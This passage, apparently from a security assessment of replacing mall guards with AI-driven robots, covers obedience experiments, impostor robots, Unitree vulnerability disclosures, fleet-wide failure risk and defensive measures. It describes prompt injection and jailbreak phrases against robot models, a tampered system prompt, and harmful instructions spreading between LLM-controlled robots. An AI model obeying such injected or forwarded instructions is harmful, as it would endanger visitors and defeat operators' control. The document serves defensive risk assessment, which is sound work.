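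The scenario in which thieves stage an incident to draw a robot away is inferred from how an operator would dispatch robots, not from a recorded theft, so we can't estimate how often it would happen. Thieves also distract human guards, but a guard who suspects a trick can stay where he is and call a colleague. If software always sends the nearest robot, anyone who watches a few real incidents can work out the rule and predict which robot will leave its post.

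The operator could limit how many robots answer a call, keep one near the most valuable shops and have someone check the ceiling cameras remotely first. These measures would slow the response to real emergencies. If one disturbance in 50 is staged (an invented figure), delaying every robot by a minute would delay help in 49 genuine cases to hinder one thief. The mall would do better to accept that people will sometimes fool the robots, and to protect valuable goods with locked cases and fixed cameras, which stay in place during a staged disturbance.

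### Obeying a robot at a door

Agrawal and Williams tested whether people would obey a robot guard. On two Sunday afternoons, they put a PR2, a large research robot with two arms, in front of a main exit of a public building. The robot told anyone who approached that the exit was closed and to use another one 30 metres away. The researchers did not recruit participants in advance, and people could walk around the robot and leave.

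In the first version, the robot spoke and held a sign saying that the exit was closed, and 29 of 37 people obeyed (78 per cent). In the second, it had no sign but rose up and spread its arms when someone kept coming, and 29 of 48 obeyed (60 per cent). People rated the second version more aggressive, at 2.35 compared with 1.73 on a scale from one to five. The threatening gestures or the missing sign may have made people less willing to obey, but a difference in obedience this large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

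Among those who saw the gestures, people who found the robot more aggressive were not significantly more or less likely to obey. *Robot authority and human obedience* (2017) adds that those who disobeyed found the robot less safe and less human-like. The experiment did not compare the robot with a human guard or an unattended notice, so it cannot show how much of the obedience was due to the robot. Some people may also have taken the detour because it was easier than squeezing past a large machine. Still, most people gave up a working exit when an unfamiliar robot told them to, which would be dangerous if the robot were wrong during a fire.

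Robots can also get people to keep doing something they dislike. In *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, about half the participants continued a tedious task at a robot's direction after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body type. If that holds in a mall, people may follow a wheeled robot's bad instructions as readily as a humanoid's.

### Opening a door for a robot

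Booth and colleagues reversed the roles and had a robot ask people for access. A hidden operator controlled a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of the two Harvard residences, where signs warned residents not to let strangers follow them inside. As someone approached, the robot asked to be let in or, in one version, out. In a third version, it carried a box of cookies, displayed the name of an invented delivery company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery.

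| What the robot did | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to leave, no disguise | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| Asked to enter, no disguise | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Asked to enter, disguised as a delivery robot | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The disguise raised the share of people on their own who admitted the robot from 19 to 76 per cent. The sample was small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference because the 95 per cent confidence intervals, roughly 7 to 43 per cent and 55 to 89 per cent, do not overlap. Groups were likely to admit the robot even without the disguise. This matters for a mall, where many people shop with family or friends.

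In 15 of the 72 encounters, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger. Some may instead have thought of a bomb only afterwards, when an interviewer asked about their concerns. Mentioning a bomb and helping the robot were not linked to a statistically significant degree.

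One student ran to the residence's security guard for help. The guard knew about the experiment and let the robot in, but in a real incident he could have stopped it. In a mall without guards, a worried visitor would have nobody nearby to tell.

People also trust other people too readily. Booth and colleagues cite a US government test from about 1999 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. A thief may therefore get in just as easily in person as by sending a robot, but sending a robot lets the thief stay away while it films the stockroom or carries something in.

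### Following a robot during a fire

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) tested people's trust in a robot during a simulated emergency, using artificial smoke and fire alarms. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, without telling them the study's purpose. A hidden researcher controlled a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", which led the volunteers to a meeting room. For some volunteers, the robot first entered the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving and a researcher said it had broken down.

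Smoke then filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered by. All of them followed it, even if it had performed badly earlier. Booth and colleagues report that 26 people took part in this evacuation, so the figure of 42 probably includes volunteers in other versions of the experiment. If all 26 obeyed, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of obedience is at least 89 per cent.

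Following the robot may have been reasonable. The back exit might have been safer, and the institute notes that people in real emergencies sometimes leave through a more familiar entrance instead of a nearby exit. The volunteers may also have trusted the university not to put them in danger. It is more worrying that the robot's earlier mistakes did not stop people from following it. Volunteers questioned it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

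*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, a 2021 review by Wagner, a member of the Georgia Tech team, describes another trial with a very different result. In this simulated evacuation, a robot persuaded only about 12 per cent of people to follow it. Wagner warns researchers not to assume that laboratory results predict how people behave in a real emergency. The two trials therefore give no usable estimate of how many people would follow a robot in a mall, where the rate might be anywhere between theirs.

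Wagner still supports evacuation robots because they could adapt their directions as conditions change. Fixed announcements can also be disastrously wrong, as when loudspeaker announcements told people in the World Trade Center to return to their desks during the 2001 attack. He wants the robots tested every year because one with an outdated map could lead people to an exit that no longer exists.

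*Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) favours having robots stay out of the crowd's way during an evacuation rather than try to lead it, partly because people may follow a faulty robot into danger. The example mall should start with this limited role. Any directions the robots give should match the fixed exit signs, so that visitors can compare the two.

### Why obedience helps an attacker

Suppose *N* people meet a robot during an evacuation, a share *r* of them obey it, and it points the wrong way with probability *q*. On average, *Nrq* people follow it the wrong way and *Nr*(1 − *q*) follow it the right way. With 100 people, 60 per cent obedience and a 5 per cent chance of error, an average of 3 people follow it the wrong way and 57 the right way. If obedience rises to 90 per cent, both averages grow by half, to 4.5 and 85.5. Making the robot more persuasive therefore helps only if it chooses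 the right exit more often than people would on their own.

An attacker who controls the robot can set *q* to 1 whenever he chooses. He would then send 60 people the wrong way at the lower rate of obedience, 90 at the higher rate, and 12 if only 12 per cent obeyed. The features that make a robot useful in an emergency, such as a uniform, a loud voice and a reputation for being right, also make it more useful to an attacker. One way to hijack it is through the spoken and visual prompt injections described earlier.

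An attacker could impersonate a security robot without hijacking one. Booth and colleagues created a convincing fake delivery company with a plastic box, a logo, some cookies and a simple website. A thief could put the mall's colours on his own robot and have it ask a shop worker to open a stockroom. Their Harvard results are the closest evidence that this might work, though students letting in a cookie delivery have less to lose than employees guarding stock.

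The real robots' appearance affects how well the disguise works. Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University, who worked on the food experiment, suggested dressing the robot as a security guard. This might deter thieves, but it would also teach visitors to obey anything in the uniform.

Asking a robot to identify itself is not enough. One group at Harvard asked a robot whether it had an entry card, and they let it in even though it only repeated its request to enter. The mall should have its doors check a robot's credentials electronically and forbid staff to open a door for a robot that fails the check. Visitors cannot check credentials this way, so the mall's robots should never ask them for money, passwords or access to anything.

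### What people say about security robots

Public attitudes appear more sceptical in interviews. For *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (2023), Marcu, Lin and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States in 2020 and showed them edited photographs of a K5 in five places, including a shopping mall, an airport and a playground. None had knowingly met a security robot, so their answers describe what they imagined.

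Many participants were comfortable with a robot in places where they expected crime, and thought it would deter criminals or bring help faster. Some thought robots posed less threat of violence to women than human guards did, a possible benefit of replacement that tests of obedience would miss. But everyone had concerns, including biased judgements, hacking and uncertainty about who was in control. One person would generally avoid a security robot but might go to it if someone was harassing them. Another thought such a large robot would be intimidating in a fairly empty shopping centre.

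Some of these concerns seem to have little influence on behaviour. Marcu and colleagues found that people worried about how much a robot acted on its own and how much a person controlled it. In the Harvard study, people's beliefs about this made no significant difference to whether they let the robot in. But the two studies questioned different people, so they do not show anyone acting against their stated views.

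The Harvard participants who said they trusted autonomous systems more were also more likely to help the robot. The correlation was 0.38, so stated trust accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in who helped. A survey in which most shoppers say they would question a robot's orders would therefore be weak evidence that they would question them with an alarm sounding.

People may also respect a robot less than they respect a guard. Marcu and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which participants cheated slightly more, and felt less guilty, in front of a robot authority than a human one. Robots could therefore be worse than guards at stopping misconduct, yet still get most people to take a different exit, because walking 30 metres is easier than giving up something they want.

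### Why the results may not carry over

The three main experiments together involved fewer than 250 people. In two of them most participants were students, and the average age at Harvard was 21. People in a mall include young children, people with dementia and shop workers who would see the robots every day. These experiments can't show whether an older visitor would be more suspicious of the robot or more dependent on its directions.

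The robot's novelty could have made people more or less likely to let it in. One Harvard student let it in only to share a video of it, and she probably wouldn't do that every morning. Others said they had left it alone because they couldn't tell what it was for. Once robots are familiar, people may help them out of habit, as they hold a door for a courier, or tease them, as the visitor in Tempe did. An afternoon's trial can't measure this change, so the mall should repeat its tests after several months.

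The experiments also involved no real danger or attacker. Frightened people might follow a robot more readily, or ignore it and run for the door they know. A criminal would adapt the request to the person, while the Harvard robot used a fixed script.

### A trial the mall could run

The company can answer some of these questions by running a trial at one site while keeping all its guards on duty. It should first submit the plan to an independent ethics committee and decide which results would make it stop the trial. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (2026) collects practical knowledge from researchers who have already run such trials.

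| Question | Test | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| How often do people obstruct the robot? | Observe normal patrols and count incidents per robot-hour | A guard nearby steps in before anyone gets hurt |
| Do visitors obey it? | It asks people to use another door 30 metres away | The first door stays usable, and the detour has no steps |
| Can a disturbance draw it away? | Actors stage a quarrel and a theft after closing time | Police and night staff know in advance |
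| Will staff admit an impostor? | An unfamiliar robot asks to enter an empty storeroom | Staff have agreed to security tests, and nobody faces punishment |
| Do people follow it in an evacuation? | Volunteers of different ages take part in an announced drill | Every route is safe, and there is no smoke |

The second test needs the comparisons that Agrawal and Williams lacked. The request should come from a plain robot, a robot in uniform, a human guard and a printed notice, each on different days. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 75 per cent obedience, the test needs about 150 independent decisions for each of the four. A family that decides together counts as one decision. The mall has 30,000 visitors a day, so collecting all 600 decisions would not take long.

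Researchers can learn a lot about obedience from a harmless request. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), after participants thought an experiment was over, a robot entered the room and asked them to fill in a 300-question form. The researchers measured compliance by how many questions people agreed to answer. A mall could use a shorter survey with a clear option to refuse.

Informed consent is difficult to get in a public hallway, because telling people that a test concerns obedience may change how they behave. Researchers studying helpful passers-by in 2025 filmed from about five metres away under an approved protocol. They gave interviewees a printed information sheet but did not seek consent from people recorded incidentally. Booth and colleagues explained their experiment afterwards, even running after people who had avoided the door, and let everyone choose whether to be included. A mall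 should also explain the test afterwards and offer that choice, put notices at its entrances and delete footage of anyone who objects. It should not interview a child without a parent's permission.

Even a carefully designed evacuation drill cannot safely show exactly how people would treat the robot in a fire. If the mall announces the drill, people will be calmer than in a fire and may treat the robot differently, but an unannounced drill risks panic and injuries among people who never agreed to take part. The mall should announce the drill and treat the result as a rough guide. Its safety plan should allow for the possibility that nearly everyone follows a robot that points the wrong way, and also for the possibility that nearly everyone ignores one that points the right way.

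## Estimating the harm when robots share one weakness

The 200 robots in the example plan would run copies of the same software, so a weakness in one probably exists in the other 199. By contrast, bribing a human guard in one mall does not make the guards in the company's other malls easier to bribe. An assessor of the robot plan therefore has to estimate how many robots could fail at once, as well as how often one robot fails. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a single fault or attack that disables or corrupts many units together.

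Human guards can also fail together. Rite Aid, for example, instructed employees in hundreds of stores to approach people on its watchlist. But employees can question an order, misunderstand it or quietly ignore it, and some may complain to a union or a newspaper. Identical robots given the same bad instruction are much more likely to act on it in the same way.

### What the robots share

Robots in a fleet can share five layers. The system prompt and the model determine how the robots interpret requests. The robot's own software, often called firmware, runs the motors, cameras and radios. The update channel delivers new versions. The control service, which usually runs in the cloud, lets the operator watch the robots and send them commands. The times in the table are rough because they depend on how the maker built the system.

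| Shared layer | Who can alter it | How fast a change spreads | How the operator could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator's staff; the maker, where it supplies default text; anyone with a stolen password | Minutes, or at the next restart | Compare the prompt on each robot with the approved copy |
| Model | The maker or the company that supplies the model | At once if the robots use it over the internet, otherwise with the next update | Repeat part of the acceptance test every week |
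| Firmware | The maker; an intruder, on each robot he controls | With the next update, or robot by robot | Read the software from a sample of robots and compare it with the maker's copy |
| Update channel | The maker; anyone who can forge an update | Hours to days | Check each new version against the maker's announcements |
| Control service | The operator, the maker or the cloud company; an intruder with access | Seconds | Look for commands that no remote operator gave |

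The control service is the most dangerous layer for an intruder to take over, because they can then send commands to the robots without changing anything on them. The model is the easiest layer to overlook. If the robots use it over the internet, the supplier can replace it overnight, and the mall's acceptance test then no longer covers the model in use.

An operator should not rely on a robot to report its own software version. An intruder who controls the robot can make it report the expected version, so a technician has to inspect some of the robots directly.

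### Three attacks with the same result

Suppose robots in several malls begin letting strangers into stockrooms. One explanation is a compromised system prompt, in which someone with access to the operator's editing tool has added a line telling the robots to admit anyone in a courier's jacket. All 200 robots follow it, although no visitor has tried to manipulate them. The operator can find the extra line by comparing the prompt with the approved copy, and remove it by restoring that copy.

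A jailbreak phrase that works on every robot is harder to trace because it doesn't change the robots' files. Someone has to say the phrase or show it to each robot, so attacking 40 malls at once would take about 40 people. A popular video could lead that many people to try it. The operator has to find the phrase in recordings of what visitors said, then block it and any close variations.

In a software intrusion, the attacker controls the robot's computer and can bypass the model, so the model's safety training offers no protection. A guardrail that runs on the same computer may also fail. The attacker may also be able to alter the logs. Restoring the prompt does not remove the intruder, so a technician may have to reinstall all the software.

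*Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk by Qu, Xu and Xiao for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, reported that prompt injection against the AI agent in Unitree's robots gave the speakers complete control of the robot's computer. An assessor should therefore ask which programs the model can start. If it can run any program, a visitor could break into the robot's software by saying a sentence to it.

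### What security audits have found

Most of the public evidence on shared robot software concerns Unitree's robots, including the G1 and the Go2. In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, says researchers concentrate on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. The number of flaws found in them therefore doesn't mean that other makers' robots are safer.

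Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed the first of these flaws, UniPwn, in September 2025. It affects the Bluetooth connection used to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. Affected robots all accepted the same secret keys, so anyone nearby who had the keys could take complete control of one. The published demonstration only restarted the robot. According to NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, all Unitree models use firmware derived from the same code (CVE-2025-35027). A robot dog and a humanoid can therefore have the same weakness.

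Makris and Finisterre also worked on the Alias Robotics study of the G1, so the two audits are not independent. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, found that several G1s protected their configuration files with the same key, and concluded that compromising one robot exposes the whole fleet. They also recorded what a G1 sent out over ten minutes. Every five minutes, without notifying its operator, the robot sent outside servers a report on its battery, joints and running programs. It also had channels that could carry sound, video and maps of its surroundings, but the researchers could not confirm that it was sending these to the servers.

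In a second experiment, the researchers ran an AI hacking agent on the G1's computer. The agent looked for weaknesses in Unitree's cloud service and prepared attacks, which the researchers did not carry out. Alias Robotics develops this agent and has a commercial interest in the paper's conclusion that robots need AI-based defences. The experiment still matters to a mall because a hacked robot is already inside the building's network. If the tills and door locks use the same network, the hacker can try to reach them too.

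Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues nevertheless considered the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. If they are right, buyers of other makes face a greater security risk. But their comparison table lists the G1 as having no secrets written into its software, which contradicts their finding about the shared keys, so the ranking is somewhat doubtful.

The third disclosure, UniBLEed, came from Olivier Laflamme in August 2026 and concerns the G1 EDU, a separate version of the G1. VulnCheck's advisory, *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*, credits him and rates the severity of the Bluetooth flaw at 7.7 out of 10. According to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), he found two ways to take complete control of the computer that runs the motors, camera and speaker, and reproduced the flaws on four robots.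 *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's write-up, in which he warns that an intruder could disable collision detection on the robot, which he says weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

Laflamme's attack required the key for the particular robot being targeted. Giving each robot a separate key offered little protection because Unitree's cloud service would release any of them to anyone with a Unitree account.

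| Audit | Affected robots | Access the attacker needed | Disclosed | Patch status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn | Unitree Go2, B2, G1 and H1 | Bluetooth range | 20 September 2025 | On 29 September, Unitree said it had completed most fixes and would release them soon |
| Alias Robotics study | Unitree G1; the same Bluetooth keys also on the H1, R1, Go2 and B2 | Bluetooth range | September 2025 | The researchers told Unitree before publication but list no fix |
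| UniBLEed | Unitree G1 EDU, firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 | A network connection for one route, Bluetooth range for the other | 27 August 2026 | Cloud service fixed in July 2026; firmware 1.5.5.0, dated 1 September, reportedly blocks the attack |

VulnCheck's advisory and the official record, *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, both say the Bluetooth attack requires no credentials. Since the July fix, however, an attacker has needed either an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). The new firmware is a less certain remedy because Laflamme had not checked whether it works, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). A mall that owns such robots should ask an independent tester to check the firmware.

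Unitree's handling of these reports seems to have improved. Makris and Finisterre first contacted the company in May 2025, and it stopped answering them in July. Piacente (2026), in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad*, describes a similar silence after the Alias Robotics researchers contacted Unitree. In 2026 the company fixed the cloud flaw about two months after Laflamme reported it and paid him a reward, and he called the collaboration close to ideal. An assessor should ask any maker how quickly it has responded to past reports, because future flaws will also need to be fixed.

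Researchers who find a flaw also have to be able to reach the operator. Nottinghamshire Police in Britain had begun testing a Go2. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he and Finisterre tried to warn the force before publishing UniPwn, but that it ignored them.

A fourth flaw meant that a Unitree robot would accept an altered firmware update as genuine, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442*. It appeared to affect every product Unitree offered on 26 February 2026. An attacker would also have needed a way to get the altered update to the robots, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) notes that nobody had publicly documented one. For a fleet of 200, however, this kind of flaw is the most worrying, because the operator's own update routine could deliver the attack.

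### Whether an attack could spread by itself

Makris and Finisterre called UniPwn "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could find and infect others within Bluetooth range without anyone's help. They inferred this from the flaw, and IEEE Spectrum reports no test on a group of robots. Laflamme tested robot-to-robot spread with UniBLEed, but on only two robots in one room. The July fix to the cloud service broke the exact method he had demonstrated.

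None of these accounts describes an outbreak among robots in use. The security company Rescana issued an alert about "active exploitation" of the UniBLEed flaws, but found no public report that criminals were using them. Its assessment covers only the first days after the disclosure, and a mall might never learn that an intruder was watching through its robots.

Distance would limit a Bluetooth attack on the example company. The five robots in a mall pass each other on patrol and may charge side by side, so an infection could plausibly reach all of them. The next mall is far out of range, so an attacker would have to visit each of the 40 malls unless the company moved an infected robot between malls for repair.

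A flaw in the control service has no such limit. Qu and colleagues also claim that a flaw in Unitree's cloud management let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. The claim comes from their own summary of their work, but a case involving robot vacuums supports the general concern. A researcher found that he could use a digital certificate taken from one Shark vacuum to send commands to others in the same region of the cloud service. He tested this on two vacuums he had bought and gained remote control of the second. In 24 hours he saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of those machines sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature. Modern Robotics & A.I. stresses that nobody had hacked those 674,000 machines and that there is no public evidence of criminal use.

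### Instructions that pass between robots

Robots that coordinate in ordinary language could also pass on a harmful instruction without any flaw in their software. One mall robot might tell the others that a corridor is closed and ask them to send people another way. If a thief had given the first robot this message, the others would still receive it from a source they normally trust.

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven software agents that ran a simulated chemistry laboratory. They sent a harmful instruction to one agent and recorded whether the group went on to cause an explosion. They used five OpenAI models from 2024 and ran 36 simulations for each combination of model and defence. Without a defence, the group avoided an explosion in 76.7 per cent of runs, so about 42 of 180 runs ended in one. The best defence gave each agent a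 false memory of refusing a similar instruction and warning the other agents. It raised the figure to 90 per cent, leaving about 18 explosions in 180 runs.

The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, failed in half its undefended runs, while two larger models never failed when their system prompts included safety instructions. The defences also tended to make agents less likely to follow harmless but unusual requests. A mall would face the same difficulty as with false warnings, because a robot that distrusts its partners may ignore a true report of a fire.

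Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, studied the same problem in simulated robots. Their attacker could speak to only one robot, which then exchanged messages with its partners. In one scenario, the robots patrolled a warehouse and had to stay in assigned zones. In the others, they either worked in a hospital, where they could misuse their cameras, or escorted dangerous cargo.

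The researchers counted 832 unsafe events. The first robot triggered 320 directly, and the other 512 (61.5 per cent) followed messages that other robots forwarded. In 368 events, the instruction passed along at least three links. An operator who looked only for contact between the attacker and a robot would therefore miss most of the unsafe events.

Testing one robot at a time did not predict how the group behaved. In the warehouse, GPT-5.1 scored 100 out of 100 for resisting harmful requests in a single-robot test, but 0.62 out of 1 for spread once the robots exchanged messages. The spread score gives extra weight to instructions that travel through several robots, so 0.62 does not mean that 62 per cent of the robots obeyed. These results suggest that the mall's acceptance test should include an attack on one robot while testers watch the other four.

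Huang and colleagues also call the attack stealthy, but they define stealth as the share of messages sent by the robots rather than the attacker. Robots that message each other often score highly on this measure, even though they give an operator more messages to inspect.

The only barrier in the experiment was a set of safety rules in each robot's system prompt, but a mall could add others. A guardrail outside the model could stop a robot at the edge of its zone, whatever its partners told it. The mall could also restrict the robots to a short list of coded messages, such as "robot 3 is busy", which cannot convey a persuasive story. The robots would then coordinate less flexibly, but five machines in one building need to tell each other very little.

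### Working out the risk for 200 robots

Suppose each of the company's 200 robots has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year. This figure is invented, because no published data give the real one. The expected number of compromised robots is 200 × 0.01 = 2 a year, whether they fail separately or together. As with the visitors' attempts in the earlier calculation, the average does not show the important difference between these two cases.

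If the failures are independent, the company will probably lose a robot or two in most years. The chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, but the chance of losing all 200 is 0.01²⁰⁰, effectively zero. If every failure has a shared cause, then on average the company loses no robots in 99 years out of 100 and all 200 in the remaining one.

The truth is likely to be in between. Suppose a tenth of each robot's risk comes from a shared cause that has a 0.1 per cent chance of occurring each year and affects every robot when it does. The other nine-tenths, about 0.9 per cent a year, comes from separate causes such as a technician's mistake. The expected number of robots affected each year is still two, and the shared cause contributes 0.2 of that.

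| In one year | Independent | A tenth shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of robots compromised | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one | 87% | 84% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more | 0.004% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance of all 200 | effectively 0 | 0.1% | 1% |

When a tenth of each robot's risk comes from a weakness they all share, the chance of at least one compromise hardly changes, but a loss of ten or more robots becomes about 25 times as likely. Nearly all the danger of a large failure comes from that shared weakness. An assessor with limited time should therefore spend more of it on the control service and the update channel than on faults that affect one robot.

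A clean record is weak evidence that the robots are safe from a shared weakness. If the true rate of compromise were 1 per cent and failures were independent, the chance of three years without a compromise would be only about 0.2 per cent, so such a record would be strong evidence that the rate was lower. If failures were fully shared, the chance would be 97 per cent, and the company would learn almost nothing from the record.

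The harm grows faster than the number of robots that fail, but the calculation treats a compromise as equally bad whenever it happens. If two robots fail in different malls, each mall still has four. If all 200 fail, 1.2 million visitors a day have no working guard, and the company needs 240 people for the next day shift. Suppose a security agency can supply 60 at short notice (another invented figure). Ten malls could return to their old staffing of six guards each, and the other 30 would have to close or open without guards.

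The estimate also assumes that a shared cause compromises every robot. If exploiting a flaw requires being within Bluetooth range, an attacker may reach only five robots per visit, even though all 200 have the flaw. For each shared weakness, the assessor should record how many robots have it and how many one attacker could reach before the operator notices.

### Limiting how many robots fail together

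Staged updates are probably the cheapest remedy. The company installs a new prompt or software on the robots in one mall, then in a few more, and in the rest only if nothing has gone wrong. If a faulty version causes trouble on the first day, it affects five robots instead of 200. An attacker can defeat this by hiding a change that stays inactive until a set date, by which time every robot has it. Staging also delays urgent repairs. If the company updates five robots at once, 20 after three days and the other 175 after seven, the robots wait an average of 6.4 days. Security fixes need a faster schedule, perhaps one mall in the morning and the others that night.

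Operators can protect prompts from tampering by signing each approved prompt with a secret key. The robots carry only a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one, so a thief who takes a robot apart finds nothing he could use to forge instructions for the others. Makers can protect firmware in the same way, and Piacente lists this among the measures that the Alias Robotics researchers recommend. A signature does not help if an employee with the secret key signs a harmful prompt, so two people should have to approve every change. Signing also does not stop a jailbreak phrase or an intruder who already controls the robot's computer.

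Using different software at different sites makes the largest losses less likely but smaller ones more common. Suppose a company buys 100 robots from each of two suppliers instead of 200 from one, and each supplier's fleet has an independent 1 per cent yearly chance of failing completely. The chance of losing all 200 falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, while the chance of losing at least 100 rises from 1 to about 2 per cent. The expected number of robots lost each year stays at two. If the second supplier has weaker security and a 3 per cent chance of failure, the expected number doubles to four. The company would also have to run two acceptance tests and train its staff on two systems.

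The benefit of using several suppliers depends on how independent they are. The Go2 and the G1 share a flaw despite their different bodies. If two makers use the same language model, one jailbreak phrase could also work on both makers' robots. The company should ask each supplier which model, code and cloud service it uses before paying extra for variety.

Keeping a robot offline stops attackers from reaching it through the cloud. As a stopgap for Unitree's robots, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to use only isolated Wi-Fi networks and turn Bluetooth off. Isolating the Wi-Fi isn't enough by itself, because an attacker within Bluetooth range doesn't need the internet. The isolated network also needs a password and checks on who is using it. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog for armed forces and security teams, that let anyone on the robot's internal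 Wi-Fi steer it and watch its cameras without logging in.

If a guard robot is fully offline, a remote operator cannot see through its cameras or stop it, and a technician has to install every fix in person. Two technicians, each visiting one mall a day, would need 20 working days to reach all 40 malls. The example company might do better to give each mall a separate network, with its own passwords and a single monitored link to the control service. An intruder in one mall would then have to break through that link to reach the others.

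The company also needs a way to stop the whole fleet, because any delay gives an attacker more time with the robots. But anyone who can send that command can leave 40 malls unguarded at once. The Vision 60 flaw also gave intruders access to the emergency stop. Another flaw in the same robot let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE had reported no solution to either flaw.

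The stop should therefore use a separate receiver that the robot's main computer cannot override, and its commands should carry their own signature. It must lower a humanoid to the floor in a controlled way, since cutting the power would make 200 machines fall. One person should be able to stop the robots in one mall immediately, while stopping them in all 40 malls could require a second person, provided that someone is always available. Restarting should require an on-site check so that an attacker cannot switch the robots back on.

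### When one fix can reach every robot

Shared software also has a large advantage, because one repair can protect the whole fleet. SharkNinja corrected the vacuum flaw in its cloud service in July 2026, and owners did not have to install anything. Unitree's change to its cloud service blocked Laflamme's demonstrated attack before he published it. Human guards are much slower to correct. If a thief finds a story that fools them, the company has to explain it to hundreds of people on different shifts, and some will forget.

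This argument is strong for weaknesses that researchers find first and that the maker can fix in a central service. It is weaker when the maker has to update the robot itself. Makris warned that an intruder could prevent a robot from installing new firmware without its owner noticing, so an update might protect only the robots that haven't been hacked yet. A jailbreak phrase can also spread online faster than the maker can test a new prompt.

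Operators can also repair a shared weakness only if a fix exists. In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, released a database of known weaknesses. Only 127 of its 255 robot records (49.8 per cent) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90 per cent for AI software. Some of the others may have fixes that nobody recorded. Still, buyers cannot assume that robot makers will fix weaknesses as promptly as software companies do.

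The example company can keep most of this advantage if all its robots use the same supported software but have separate keys, separate mall networks and staged updates. Its contract should oblige the maker to supply security fixes by a fixed deadline for as long as the robots are in service. Before dismissing any guards, the company should rehearse the worst case by withdrawing every robot from a few malls, without warning the agency that is supposed to send replacement guards, and measuring how long the replacements take to arrive.

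## Choosing a delimited setting for the robot

The example company could avoid many of these dangers by using its robots only where little can go wrong. A delimited setting defines where and when a robot may operate, who may be present, which tasks it may do and which actions it may take. "The mall at night" is too vague because it doesn't specify whether the robot may enter shops, approach cleaners or take orders from them. A good description lets a stranger watching the robot tell whether it is within its limits.

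### Setting the limits one by one

The company has to decide eight things. The right-hand column gives possible values for the example mall after closing time.

| Limit | What the company has to specify | Closed mall at night |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Where the robot may go, and where it may not stop | Public walkways on two floors; no shops; no stopping near exits or escalators |
| Hours | When it may move, and where it waits the rest of the time | 11 p.m. to 6 a.m.; otherwise in a locked charging room |
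| People present | Who may be near it, and what happens if someone else appears | Listed guards, cleaners and contractors; anyone else triggers a call to the remote operator |
| Speed and distance | How fast it may move, and how close to people | Walking speed; it slows down when it detects a person and keeps its distance |
| Permitted actions | A complete list, with everything else forbidden | Patrol, film, report, play recorded messages |
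| Tools carried | Everything attached to it or in its hands | Cameras and a lamp; no arms, no keys |
| Who may instruct it | Which people, and through which channel | Two supervisors through an authenticated radio; anyone may tell it to stop |
| Network access | Which systems it can reach | The control service only; no tills or door locks |

Limiting who is around the robot can also mean requiring someone to be there. According to NDTV Profit, humanoids have joined human officers on foot patrols in commercial areas of Bantian, so an officer is close by if a robot fails.

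The tools a robot carries need a separate limit because they change the harm a mistake can cause. If a robot carries an electronic key, whoever controls the robot can open doors with it.

The faster the robot moves, the further it must stay from people. A robot that moves at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then slows at rate *a* needs a gap of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *u*(*t* + *v*/*a*) to stop before it touches someone running towards it at speed *u*. Suppose it reacts in half a second, slows by 1 metre per second every second, and meets a child running at 2 metres per second (invented values). It needs about 5.2 metres at 1.34 metres per second, the top speed of the patrol robot in Ohio, and about 2.4 metres at 0.5 metres per second. An empty hall has room for either gap, but on a busy Saturday the robot could not keep even the smaller one and would have to stand still or accept some contact.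 A humanoid should also stay at least its own height away from people, in case it falls.

### Limits on place and limits on capability

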